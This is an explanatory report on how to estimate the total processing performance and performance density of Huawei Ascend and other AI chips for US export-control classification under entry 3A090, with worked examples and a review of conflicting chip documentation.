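# Estimating the performance of Chinese AI chips for export-control decisions

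## The chips, the rule and the missing specifications

The United States restricts exports of AI chips according to how fast they can calculate. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the silicon. American designers such as Nvidia and AMD publish most of the specifications needed to calculate both measures, but Chinese designers publish much less. Huawei, the largest of them, announces only a few headline numbers for each of its Ascend chips, so the manufacturers, customers and officials who have to apply or set the rule work from estimates.

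### Dies, packages and number formats

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for matrix arithmetic, the multiplying and adding of large tables of numbers that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes in its analysis of Huawei's prospects that "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the complete device. A foundry (a company that manufactures chips for other firms) prints many dies on a round wafer and cuts them apart. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a package, the finished part that goes on a circuit board. A logic die, which does the calculation, cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two, and so, by Epoch AI's account, do Huawei's recent chips. For these chips,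 mistaking a per-die figure for a per-package one produces an error of a factor of two.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the logic dies. The logic and memory rest on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very dense wiring, whose short connections let data move far faster than it could across a circuit board. TPP does not account for memory, even though a processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

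The number format is how the chip represents a number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise but need less circuitry and data traffic, so halving the length usually lets the same chip perform about twice as many operations per second. A speed means little without its format, and a company that wants to advertise a high speed will quote the shortest format its chip supports.

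Designers state a chip's speed in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS). The figure is a theoretical peak. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that tracks more than 180 AI chips from over 30 Chinese organisations, it is usually calculated by multiplying clock speed (cycles per second) by the number of operations the chip can perform in each cycle. The number of operations per cycle depends on how many cores, the repeated calculating blocks on a die, are switched on. Manufacturers often disable defective cores and still sell the die.

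A chip's datasheet normally lists peak throughput for each number format, memory capacity and bandwidth, the speed of the links to other chips, and power draw. Nvidia also published architecture papers for its A100 and H100 generations that give the die area, manufacturing process, number of active cores and clock speed. Outsiders can use these details to recompute the peak throughput and check Nvidia's figure.

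### How US law reaches a chip made in China

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of commercial goods and of goods with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR's control list covers advanced computing chips under entry 3A090. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density determine whether it falls under that entry. The controls date from October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later.

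The EAR can apply to a chip that Huawei designs in Shenzhen and a Chinese foundry makes in Shanghai through a family of provisions called foreign direct product rules. These rules extend the EAR to some foreign-made goods because US technology, software or equipment went into making them. A Federal Register (2022) notice gathered the rules in one place.

One of them covers advanced computing specifically. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table, it has three conditions:

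- The item is the direct product of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of such US technology or software.
- The item falls under 3A090 or one of a few related entries.
- Someone involved has "knowledge" that the item is going to one of a group of countries that includes China, or into equipment for a company with its headquarters there. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

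The rule also covers designs. Technology that a Chinese-headquartered company develops for producing a wafer or die can meet the third condition before any chip exists.

The other route is the Entity List, a US register of foreign companies and other bodies that may not receive goods subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without a licence. Huawei has been on it since May 2019. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a further requirement for transactions involving Huawei and its affiliates, which the list marks with footnote 1. According to BIS, the rule covers foreign-made items that come from specified US technology or from equipment derived from it, where there is knowledge that a footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction or that the item will go into something the company makes, buys or orders. The rule ended Huawei's production at TSMC,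 the Taiwanese foundry that had made its first large AI chip.

The Entity List rule has no performance test. A foundry with US-derived tools needs a licence to make a Huawei chip even if the chip is slow. For a designer without such a footnote, the TPP figure can settle the matter, so the estimates carry most legal weight for companies other than the one that attracts most of the attention. (Some other Chinese designers carry a footnote 4, which works in much the same way.)

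The *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that Chinese chips that meet the 3A090 parameters probably depended on US design software, on equipment derived from US technology, or on both. The designer therefore probably needed a licence to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry probably needed one to send the chips back, even when both companies are in China. BIS bases this on likelihood and does not claim to know how each chip was designed and made.

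### The Ascend line

Huawei's chips are the best documented Chinese accelerators, so most published estimates concern them. The other main designers are Cambricon, Baidu (with its Kunlun chips), Alibaba (through its subsidiary T-Head), Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon.

The 910B dates below come from CSET, which found the chip in technical documents from October 2022 and thinks Huawei did not market it before early 2023. The 910C date comes from a Chinese press report relayed in TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 950 dates come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, and the 960 dates from AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). SMIC is China's leading foundry, and "7 nm" and "N+3" are names for generations of manufacturing process.

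| Chip | Date | Manufacture, as reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | TSMC, 7 nm |
| Ascend 910B | In documents from October 2022 | SMIC, 7 nm |
| Ascend 910C | Mass production from early 2025 | Two logic dies per package, many of them from TSMC |
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | SMIC, N+3; cheaper, slower memory |
| Ascend 950DT | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Same logic die as the 950PR; faster memory |
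| Ascend 960DT | Announced for the first quarter of 2027 | SMIC, N+3 expected |
| Ascend 960PR | Announced for the third quarter of 2027 | SMIC, N+3 expected |

The suffix PR stands for prefill (the stage in which a model processes its prompt) and recommendation, the work those chips are intended for. DT stands for decode (the stage in which the model generates its answer) and training. The names can also cause confusion. The first generation included a chip called the "910 B", with a space, which is different from the second-generation "910B". The BIS guidance of May 2025 lists an Ascend 910D, which does not appear in the roadmap Huawei presented four months later.

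### What Huawei publishes and what it leaves out

Until recently Huawei said almost nothing about future chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* describes the September 2025 keynote as the company's first official long-range plan for the line. In the keynote, Xu gave FP8 and FP4 throughput, chip-to-chip bandwidth, launch dates, and some memory capacities and bandwidths, but no die area, manufacturing process, clock speed or core count. Huawei updated the plan a year later, and the industry analyst Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, still found numbers in it that needed a datasheet.

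Figures for chips that do not yet exist are also targets, which can change. Xu had scheduled the 960 for late 2027. By September 2026 Huawei had split it into two versions and brought one forward by three quarters. The other version's FP4 performance was double what people had expected, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

Die area is the clearest gap in the specifications, and performance density cannot be calculated without it. CSET gave the original 910's compute die as 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, or about 456 square millimetres. For the 910B, it could only set out two possibilities. Huawei might have kept a die with 32 cores and switched on the 20 to 25 that worked, or it might have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips out of each wafer. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has two dies of roughly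 665 square millimetres each and the 950 has two of roughly 400, but these figures are not Huawei's.

The chips' manufacturing processes are also reported but unconfirmed. CSET says only that the 910B is "believed" to use SMIC's 7 nm process, and the claim that the 950PR uses N+3 comes from analysts and press accounts such as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

Clock speeds and core counts appear in scattered technical documents, but the documents disagree. CSET reviewed documents for both generations of the 910 and for more than 20 server products that contain the chips. Some listed the 910B4, the slowest second-generation model, at 1.5 GHz and others at 1.65 GHz. The 910B3 was listed with the same clock speed, core count and design as the 910B4 but with higher performance (313 TFLOPS, compared with 280), which cannot be right. CSET concluded that the clock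 speed was a misprint.

The 910C is a worse case. Its documentation first specified 50 cores for the top model and later 24, which CSET took to mean that Huawei had given up on doubling the 910B. But according to a report relayed by TrendForce, the 910C that went into mass production in 2025 joins two 910B chips in one package. If so, the later document was a poor guide to the product customers received.

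Even the figures Huawei publishes may not be comparable from one chip to the next. Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the computation, and one or two smaller vector units. CSET found that Huawei counted only the matrix units toward the first generation's peak performance, which gave 320 TFLOPS in FP16, but counted both kinds of unit for the second generation, which gave 400. Counting both would have given the first chip 340, so a quarter of the advertised gain of 80 TFLOPS came from the change in counting.

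Labels can mislead in the same way. Huawei calls the memory on the 950PR a low-cost HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably not HBM, because its bandwidth is half that of the 910C and because it sits too far from the logic dies in a purported photograph of the chip. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on a bandwidth figure and one image of uncertain origin. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* notes that Huawei has released few production details, which could settle the question.

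Huawei does not appear to have explained why it doesn't publish these specifications, so every account of its motives is inference. The most persuasive is that publishing them could put its suppliers at risk. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix, and Huawei had bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, circumventing US controls. A datasheet with an exact die size and process would help an investigator trace such parts. The timing also fits, since the die with known dimensions dates from when Huawei could openly use TSMC.

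Uneven manufacturing may also explain the missing specifications. CSET infers from the reduced core counts that SMIC had low yields (few working dies per wafer) or too little capacity, and it believes that Huawei first documented the top 910B model with 25 active cores and later cut it to 24. A company in that position might well avoid committing to a specification, but this is a guess based on CSET's inferences, which are themselves uncertain.

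Ordinary commercial secrecy is surely part of the reason Huawei withholds these details, but it is a weaker explanation than it seems, because Nvidia also has competitors and published the same details for its A100 and H100. Huawei discloses roughly what helps sell a chip and withholds what would show how and where it was made. This pattern is consistent with keeping information from either rivals or regulators.

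### Who needs the number

A foundry needs to know a chip's performance before making it, because producing a chip that reaches the 3A090 limits for a Chinese customer without a licence may break US law. The foundry can measure the die in the design files and knows its own process, but it may have only the customer's claim about the chip's speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added due diligence procedures for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. A further rule of November 2026 tightened the controls on both, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

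Buyers and users assess a chip's performance later, when it is already on sale, and without its design files. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, among other places. A data centre operator there would want to know what an Ascend chip can do for commercial reasons, and also because BIS has warned that using a Chinese chip that meets the 3A090 standard may itself violate the EAR.

Governments need a different kind of estimate. Officials who decide which American chips may go to China want to know what Chinese buyers could get at home, and in what quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain semiconductors. A ten per cent error in one chip's speed hardly affects a judgement about a whole industry's output, but it can determine whether a foundry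 may take an order for a design just under the limit.

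## Calculating the controlled figures from a complete specification

Classifying a chip that has a full datasheet takes one multiplication and sometimes a division. Most mistakes come from starting with the wrong number, such as a speed that includes operations the rule excludes, or the area of one die when the package holds two. The definitions are in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry as it stood in February 2025.

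### Total processing performance

The basic step in matrix arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate: the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. BIS uses the term MacTOPS for the peak number of these steps per second, in trillions, and defines total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The 2 is there because the chip industry, by convention, counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. A datasheet's TFLOPS figure (or TOPS, for whole-number formats) normally includes it already, so someone classifying a chip from its datasheet only multiplies the published speed by the bit length. BIS gives the examples of 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which both come to 4,800, the main limit.

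An operation's bit length is the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication. Many chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, and those operations count as 8-bit. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one, the operation counts as 16-bit.

Most AI chips support several number formats, and the classifier has to use the one that gives the highest TPP. The formats often give the same TPP, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed. The results differ when a designer gives one format extra circuitry. For example, a chip with 500 TFLOPS in FP8 and 1,500 in FP4 has a TPP of 4,000 in FP8 and 6,000 in FP4, so its legal value is 6,000.

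The speed must be the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its product literature. This helps a classifier who has little information beyond that literature. The rule is less clear if the literature understates the chip's speed, though the words "maximum value theoretically possible" suggest that the chip's actual maximum would apply.

TPP also covers every processing unit on the integrated circuit. If a package has two logic dies, the natural reading is that both count, because the definition of area refers to "logic dies" in the plural. The notes do not define "processing unit", which matters for Huawei's Ascend chips because they have separate matrix and vector units.

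### Performance density

The second figure is a simple ratio:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. Older processes make planar transistors, which lie flat on the silicon. Starting with roughly the 16 and 14 nm generations, manufacturers raised part of the transistor into a fin, which the gate wraps around. All the leading AI chips use these transistors or their successors.

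The area includes the whole of each qualifying logic die, even cores that the manufacturer has switched off and regions that do no arithmetic. It excludes memory dies, and also passive interposers because they contain no logic. A separate die that only handles input and output counts, and so lowers the density, if its transistors are non-planar, but not if it was made on an older planar process.

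Putting two identical dies in a package doubles both the TPP and the area, so the performance density stays the same. Dividing the TPP of one die by the area of both would incorrectly halve the density.

### The tests in order

Entry 3A090 applies to graphics processors, neural processors, programmable logic and several other kinds of chip, so the name a designer gives its product makes little difference. Paragraphs .a and .b cover processors. (Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately.) For a chip designed or marketed for data centres, the tests in the Bureau of Industry and Security text reduce to this sequence:

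1. If the TPP is 4,800 or more, the chip falls under 3A090.a, whatever its area.
2. If the TPP is below 1,600, the chip is outside both paragraphs.
3. For a TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800, calculate the density. At 5.92 or more, the chip falls under 3A090.a.
4. At a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92, it falls under 3A090.b.
5. At a density of at least 1.6 but below 3.2, it falls under 3A090.b if the TPP is 2,400 or more. Otherwise it is outside.
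6. At a density below 1.6, it is outside.

A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic for its density to fall below 1.6, far more than a single die can have. Any data-centre chip with one logic die and a TPP of 2,400 or more is therefore controlled, and its area only affects whether it falls under .a or .b.

A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres is outside the entry if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. A gaming chip that its maker also markets for servers does not qualify for this exclusion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the purpose was to keep the expanded limits from covering more and more chips not intended for data centres as technology advanced.

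Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card reaches about 660 TFLOPS in FP8, a TPP of roughly 5,280, so it falls under 3A090.a even though it is a consumer product. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. A data-centre chip with the same performance density, more than 7, would fall under 3A090.a, but the exception keeps this gaming card out of the entry entirely.

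The classification then determines which licence exceptions are available. Exporters can use Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for data-centre chips under .b and for non-data-centre chips under .a. For exports to China, they must first notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the agencies have 25 days to object. In April 2024 BIS moved the cases that need no notification, such as transfers within China, into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). Neither exception covers data-centre chips under .a. NAC also leaves Entity List requirements in place, so it would not help a foundry that makes chips for Huawei.

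These limits date from 2023, and the rule of 19 November 2026 does not appear to have changed them. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes new controls on remote access, a licence requirement for five more countries and stricter presumptions for foundries, but no new limit or formula. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) doesn't list one among the main changes either.

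The consequences of a classification did change. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule replaced a worldwide licence requirement with narrower ones and removed two licence exceptions that still appear in the 2025 text. Anyone classifying a real chip should therefore use the current entry, not an older copy.

### Two worked examples

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has 108 active cores. Each contains four matrix units, and each unit performs 256 FP16 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. At the top clock speed of 1.41 GHz, that comes to about 156 trillion per second, so MacTOPS is 156 and the datasheet speed is 312 TFLOPS.

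TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The shorter formats give the same TPP, since 624 TOPS at 8 bits and 1,248 at 4 bits both come to 4,992. The 64-bit format gives only 1,248, because the chip is much slower at it. With a TPP above 4,800, the A100 falls under 3A090.a, and the classifier can stop there. Its die area is 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. The A100 therefore also meets the density test, exceeding the threshold by about two per cent.

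Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the 2023 rule. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 but runs far slower. Its widely reported peak is 148 TFLOPS in FP16 and 296 in FP8.

TPP = 148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400, where a data-centre chip is controlled only if its density is 3.2 or more. The H20 is therefore narrowly outside both paragraphs. It would have fallen under .b if its FP16 speed had been 150 TFLOPS, giving a TPP of 2,400, or if its die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres at its existing speed. Nvidia evidently chose the specification with the limits in mind.

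The H20 also gives some evidence on how to count processing units. Besides its matrix units, it has general-purpose cores that reach about 44 TFLOPS in FP32, which would add 1,408 to its TPP. If the law required counting both, the TPP would be 3,776 and the chip would fall under .b. Nvidia sold the H20 in China for more than a year without a licence, which suggests that in practice only the faster matrix units count. This inference rests on one company's conduct, however, and the wording of the note could support a stricter reading.

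In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, even though the chip was outside 3A090. According to Nvidia, the requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, neither of which TPP measures.

### Sparsity and the H200

Entry 3A090 uses a chip's speed on dense matrices, in which every value is used in the calculation, even if the chip can also process sparse ones. Nvidia's recent chips can do both. If a developer prunes a model so that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the weight matrix is sparse, and the chip can skip the zeros and finish in about half the time. Nvidia's datasheets often lead with the sparse speed, which is twice the dense speed, and press tables copy it without the footnote that labels it as sparse.

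The H200 shows how large the error can be. Tables commonly list it at about 4 PFLOPS in FP8. Nvidia's exact figure is 3,958 TFLOPS with sparsity, which would give a TPP of 31,664. The dense speed is 1,979 TFLOPS, half the sparse speed.

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Official policy confirms the lower value. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now reviews some applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives the H200 as an example, but the H200 would not qualify if its TPP were above 31,000.

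The new data-centre rule gives about the same number. It requires a licence for chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which works out to 16,000 TPP per chip.

Using the sparse speed instead of the dense one doesn't change the H200's classification, because both give a TPP far above 4,800, but it can change the classification of chips nearer the limits. Doubling the H20's speed, for example, gives a TPP of 4,736 and a performance density of 5.82, which would put an uncontrolled chip under 3A090.b. Comparing Nvidia's sparse speed with a competitor's dense speed also understates the competitor's relative speed by half.

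### Why density replaced interconnect speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled these chips in October 2022. The rule covered a chip if its processing rate, calculated with a slightly different formula, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second threshold was sensible because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave them idle.

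A designer could technically comply with the rule by slowing the links without slowing the processor. Nvidia did this with the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Its calculating speed was still 312 TFLOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that it wanted to control chips that fell below the original limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

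Removing the interconnect condition brought the A800 back under control because its TPP alone was high enough. Buyers could still have avoided the rule by assembling the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. The density test was meant to prevent this, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

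Density works for this purpose because it doesn't change when a designer divides a die. If the A100's design were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would fall under 3A090.a. Thirds would also fall under .a, with a TPP of 1,664 each, but quarters, at 1,248, would not, because nothing below 1,600 is controlled at any density. Presumably BIS judged that the cost of packaging and connecting that many small chips would limit their appeal.

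A designer can still reduce performance density by using more silicon for the same speed, as Nvidia did with the H20. That makes computing power more expensive, and is especially unattractive to a Chinese company whose foundry can supply few advanced wafers.

In the 2023 notice, BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the transfer-rate parameter in the revised entry. But the entry as published in 2025 has no such parameter, and law firms said in 2023 that it had been removed. The reply looks like a drafting error.

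### Why the law uses peak speed

The controlled figures use a chip's theoretical peak rather than its measured performance, even though a chip almost never reaches that peak on real work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not directly explain this choice in 2023, but the complaints it was answering suggest a reason. Companies had told BIS that the 2022 formula depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently. BIS considered publishing a practitioner's guide, then decided to simplify the calculation instead, and said that the new definition rested on "objective criteria".

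A measured speed would be much harder to define objectively. It depends on the size of the matrices, the software, the cooling and the skill of the person running the test, and a seller who wanted a low result could easily get one. Programmers also usually get more speed from a chip a year after its launch than at launch, so a limit on measured speed could bring a product under control after thousands of units had shipped.

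A peak figure is also practical because exporters and foundries have to classify some chips before a working sample exists, and they can calculate a peak from the design. The EAR already used a peak figure for whole computers, called Adjusted Peak Performance, which adds up the performance of many chips.

Because of this choice, TPP can be a poor guide to how useful a chip is. The H20, for example, has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it generates a model's answers far faster than one would expect from its TPP. Under the 2026 licensing policy, officials consider memory bandwidth when they review an application, but a processor's classification under 3A090 still does not depend on it.

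### What a classifier needs

For a Chinese chip, some of the inputs are much harder to find than others.

| Input | What it affects | Difficulty for a Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in each supported format | TPP | Moderate: designers often publish only one or two formats |
| Dense or sparse speed | TPP, by a factor of two | Moderate: depends on how clearly the designer labels the figure |
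| Units included in the speed | TPP | Moderate: Huawei changed its method between generations |
| Clock speed, active cores and operations per cycle, if no speed is published | TPP | Hard: documents conflict |
| Number of logic dies, and whether the speed is for one die or the package | TPP and density, by a factor of two | Moderate: often reported, seldom official |
| Area of every logic die | Density | Hardest: rarely published, and usually needs a sample or a good photograph |
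| Planar or non-planar transistors | Which dies count towards the area | Easy for the main dies, harder for any supporting die |
| Intended market | The data-centre exception | Easy for a chip sold in servers |

Despite the secrecy around SMIC's manufacturing, someone classifying a chip doesn't need to know which version of the 7 nm process SMIC used. All versions have non-planar transistors, so the die's area is included in the performance density calculation.

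Die area matters only when the TPP is between 1,600 and 4,800, and even then a rough value may be enough. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under .b if its logic area is between about 340 and 625 square millimetres. An estimate of 450, give or take 100, is enough to classify the chip, but an estimate of 600 with the same margin is not, because at 700 the chip would be outside the entry.

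## Reconstructing a chip's performance from documents

An analyst without a sample of a chip can calculate its peak speed from three numbers: the operations each core performs per clock cycle, the number of active cores and the clock speed. Huawei rarely gives all three in one place, so most of the work is collecting them from different documents and checking that they describe the same model. If Huawei has also advertised a speed for that model, the analyst can compare the two figures. A close match supports all three inputs, while a mismatch means that an input is wrong or that Huawei counted something the analyst did not.

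### Which documents to trust

The table lists the usual sources, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Source | What it usually supplies | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's architecture papers | Operations per cycle, layout of the cores | Cover a design, not each model on sale |
| Developer and driver documentation | Model names, active cores, clock speeds | Misprints, and changes between versions |
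| Server makers' specification sheets | Speed and memory of the installed chip | Loose model names, figures copied from the designer |
| Keynote slides | Rounded peak speeds, launch dates | Targets for chips that do not exist yet |
| Customers' research papers | Cores and memory in the authors' own machines | Peak speeds copied from elsewhere |
| Press reports | Dates, comparisons, details from suppliers | Missing labels and misread figures |
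| Leaks | Details that nobody has published | Unknown origin |

The ranking mostly reflects how quickly someone would notice a mistake in each source. A programmer who divides work among 24 cores on a chip that has 20 will soon discover the error, so Huawei has a reason to correct its developer documentation. It has less reason to correct a keynote slide, because no software depends on it.

This order depends on the question. A customer's paper can be better evidence of a chip's core count than a keynote, but the peak speed in the same paper may come from an old brochure. Legal classification is another exception. It starts from the maker's highest claim, so a brochure matters even if an engineer would distrust it.

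### The core-count formula

CSET's comparison of the first two generations of the Ascend 910 is a good worked example because it gives its formula and its corrections. CSET took the design of the cores from an IEEE paper on the first chip's architecture, and the models, core counts and clock speeds from technical documents.

The operations per cycle come from the design of the core. According to TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, each core of the original 910 has 4,096 units that can each perform one FP16 multiply-accumulate per cycle. (Huawei calls the matrix unit a Cube, and 4,096 is 16 × 16 × 16.) At two operations each, that makes 8,192. CSET uses a total of 8,704 for a second-generation core, and the remaining 512 are the work of its two vector units. The formula is therefore:

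Peak FP16 speed in TFLOPS = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

A gigahertz is a billion cycles per second, so the multiplication gives billions of operations per second, and dividing by 1,000 turns them into trillions. For the 910B3, which has 20 active cores, the result at 1.8 GHz is:

8,704 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 313.3 TFLOPS

Huawei's documents give 313 TFLOPS, but only after CSET's correction to the clock speed. The printed speed of 1.65 GHz would give 287 TFLOPS. CSET treated it as a misprint and used the 910B2's clock speed instead, which produced the advertised figure. A wrong core count could also explain the mismatch, but 22 cores at 1.65 GHz would give 316 TFLOPS, which fits less well. The correction is probably right, but it is an inference, and it moves the chip's TPP from below the 4,800 limit to above it.

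The match is less exact for the 910B4. Its two documented clock speeds, 1.5 and 1.65 GHz, give 261 and 287 TFLOPS, while Huawei's own figure is 280. CSET preferred the higher clock speed because its result is closer, though still about 2.5 per cent above Huawei's figure. A clock speed of 1.61 GHz would give 280 TFLOPS, so Huawei may have rounded one of the numbers.

| Model | Active cores | Clock speed (GHz) | Calculated peak (TFLOPS) | Memory | How firm the figures are |
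|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1 | 25, later 24 | About 1.84 | 400 | 64 GB | Clock speed worked back from Huawei's 400 TFLOPS |
| 910B2 | 24 | 1.8 | 376 | 64 GB | A later paper gives the same core count |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8, corrected from 1.65 | 313 | 64 GB | Matches Huawei's figure |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65, or 1.5 in some documents | 287 | 32 GB | Huawei gives 280 |

The formula can also estimate missing figures. CSET found no official speed for the later, 24-core version of the 910B1. If Huawei kept the clock speed of the 25-core version, the chip would reach 384 TFLOPS.

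### What Huawei counted

The best 910 has 320 TFLOPS and the best 910B has 400. CSET attributes 40 of the 80 extra TFLOPS to a faster clock and 20 to the second vector unit in each core. The other 20 come from the change in counting.

The formula supports the claim that Huawei counted the vector units in its performance figures for the second generation. With the matrix units alone, the 910B3 would reach 295 TFLOPS, less than the 313 in the documents.

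CSET concluded that the first generation's vector-unit speed could be added to its matrix-unit speed, because the IEEE paper describes the units as working in parallel. Huawei may still have had a good reason to leave the vector units out. As CSET reads the documentation, machine-learning software could not use them directly until the second generation. If so, it would be unfair to call the change in counting an accounting trick, because it also reflects something new that programmers could do with the chip.

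CSET's figures for how much each cause contributes are harder to reproduce. In the formula, the vector units account for 512 of 8,704 operations, or about 24 of the 910B1's 400 TFLOPS, but CSET attributes 40 TFLOPS to the new vector unit and the change in counting combined.

The likely source of the problem is the estimate that the first chip would have reached 340 TFLOPS under the new method. Multiplying 320 by 8,704 and dividing by 8,192 gives exactly 340, but this credits the older core's single vector unit with the output of two. If each unit performs 256 operations per cycle, the first chip would have reached 330. The change in counting would then explain about an eighth of the advertised increase, not a quarter. (CSET's 340 would be correct if the older unit was twice as wide as each of the newer ones, but then the second unit would have added no throughput.)

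Comparing only the matrix units avoids the question. Their peak performance rose from 320 TFLOPS to about 376, an increase of 18 per cent. CSET's adjusted figures, 340 and 400, give the same percentage, so its main conclusion that the improvement was real but smaller than advertised still holds.

The same arithmetic shows how Huawei achieved it. If all 32 cores of the best 910 were active, its clock ran at about 1.22 GHz. The 910B1's clock ran 50 per cent faster, at 1.84 GHz, but the loss of seven cores cancelled most of that gain. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* instead put the likely increase in performance at 25 per cent and attributed it to a proportionally larger area of silicon. That matches the official figure, but extra silicon is a poor explanation because the newer chip has fewer active cores.

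CSET's documents list only active cores, so they could not show whether the 910B had other cores that Huawei had switched off. Photographs of the silicon can show switched-off cores too, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes images in which the 910B has fewer cores than the 910. This favours CSET's second explanation, that Huawei redesigned the die, though Huawei could also have switched off some cores on the new die.

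### What users' papers confirm

Researchers who program Ascend chips have independently described some of the same hardware. *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a compression method developed on the 910B2 and describes the chip as having 24 cores, each with one matrix unit and two vector units. The researchers' software ran on the vector units, so they had a practical reason to count them correctly. Several of the researchers work at Huawei, which makes a mistake less likely but also makes the paper less independent.

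Yang and colleagues also report that the chip has no hardware support for FP8, so an analyst should not assume an FP8 speed for it. Its matrix units do support 8-bit integers. At 376 TFLOPS in FP16, the chip's TPP is 376 × 16, or about 6,000. Its TPP for 8-bit integers would be the same if it processes them twice as fast as FP16, as TechInsights reports for the original 910.

*Ascend-SpMM* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2027) also provides evidence on whether to add the matrix and vector speeds together. The researchers used Huawei's Atlas 800I A2 server, where the matrix and vector units are physically separate cores with their own memory access. In one test, writing to memory took less time when both kinds of core did it at once than when either kind did it alone. This supports CSET's assumption that the units can work at the same time, but it does not show that both can reach their peak arithmetic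 speed together.

Peak speeds in users' papers deserve more suspicion. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the first-generation 910A a peak of 256 TFLOPS, citing an earlier publication. It reports a measured speed of 65.3 TFLOPS, or 77 per cent of the possible maximum, on a calculation that needs three FP16 multiplications for each result. The chip can therefore sustain at least three times that speed, or 196 TFLOPS, in FP16. The 77 per cent depends on the cited peak, and would fall to 61 per cent if the true peak were 320 TFLOPS, as for the best 910.

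### Huawei's roadmap in TPP

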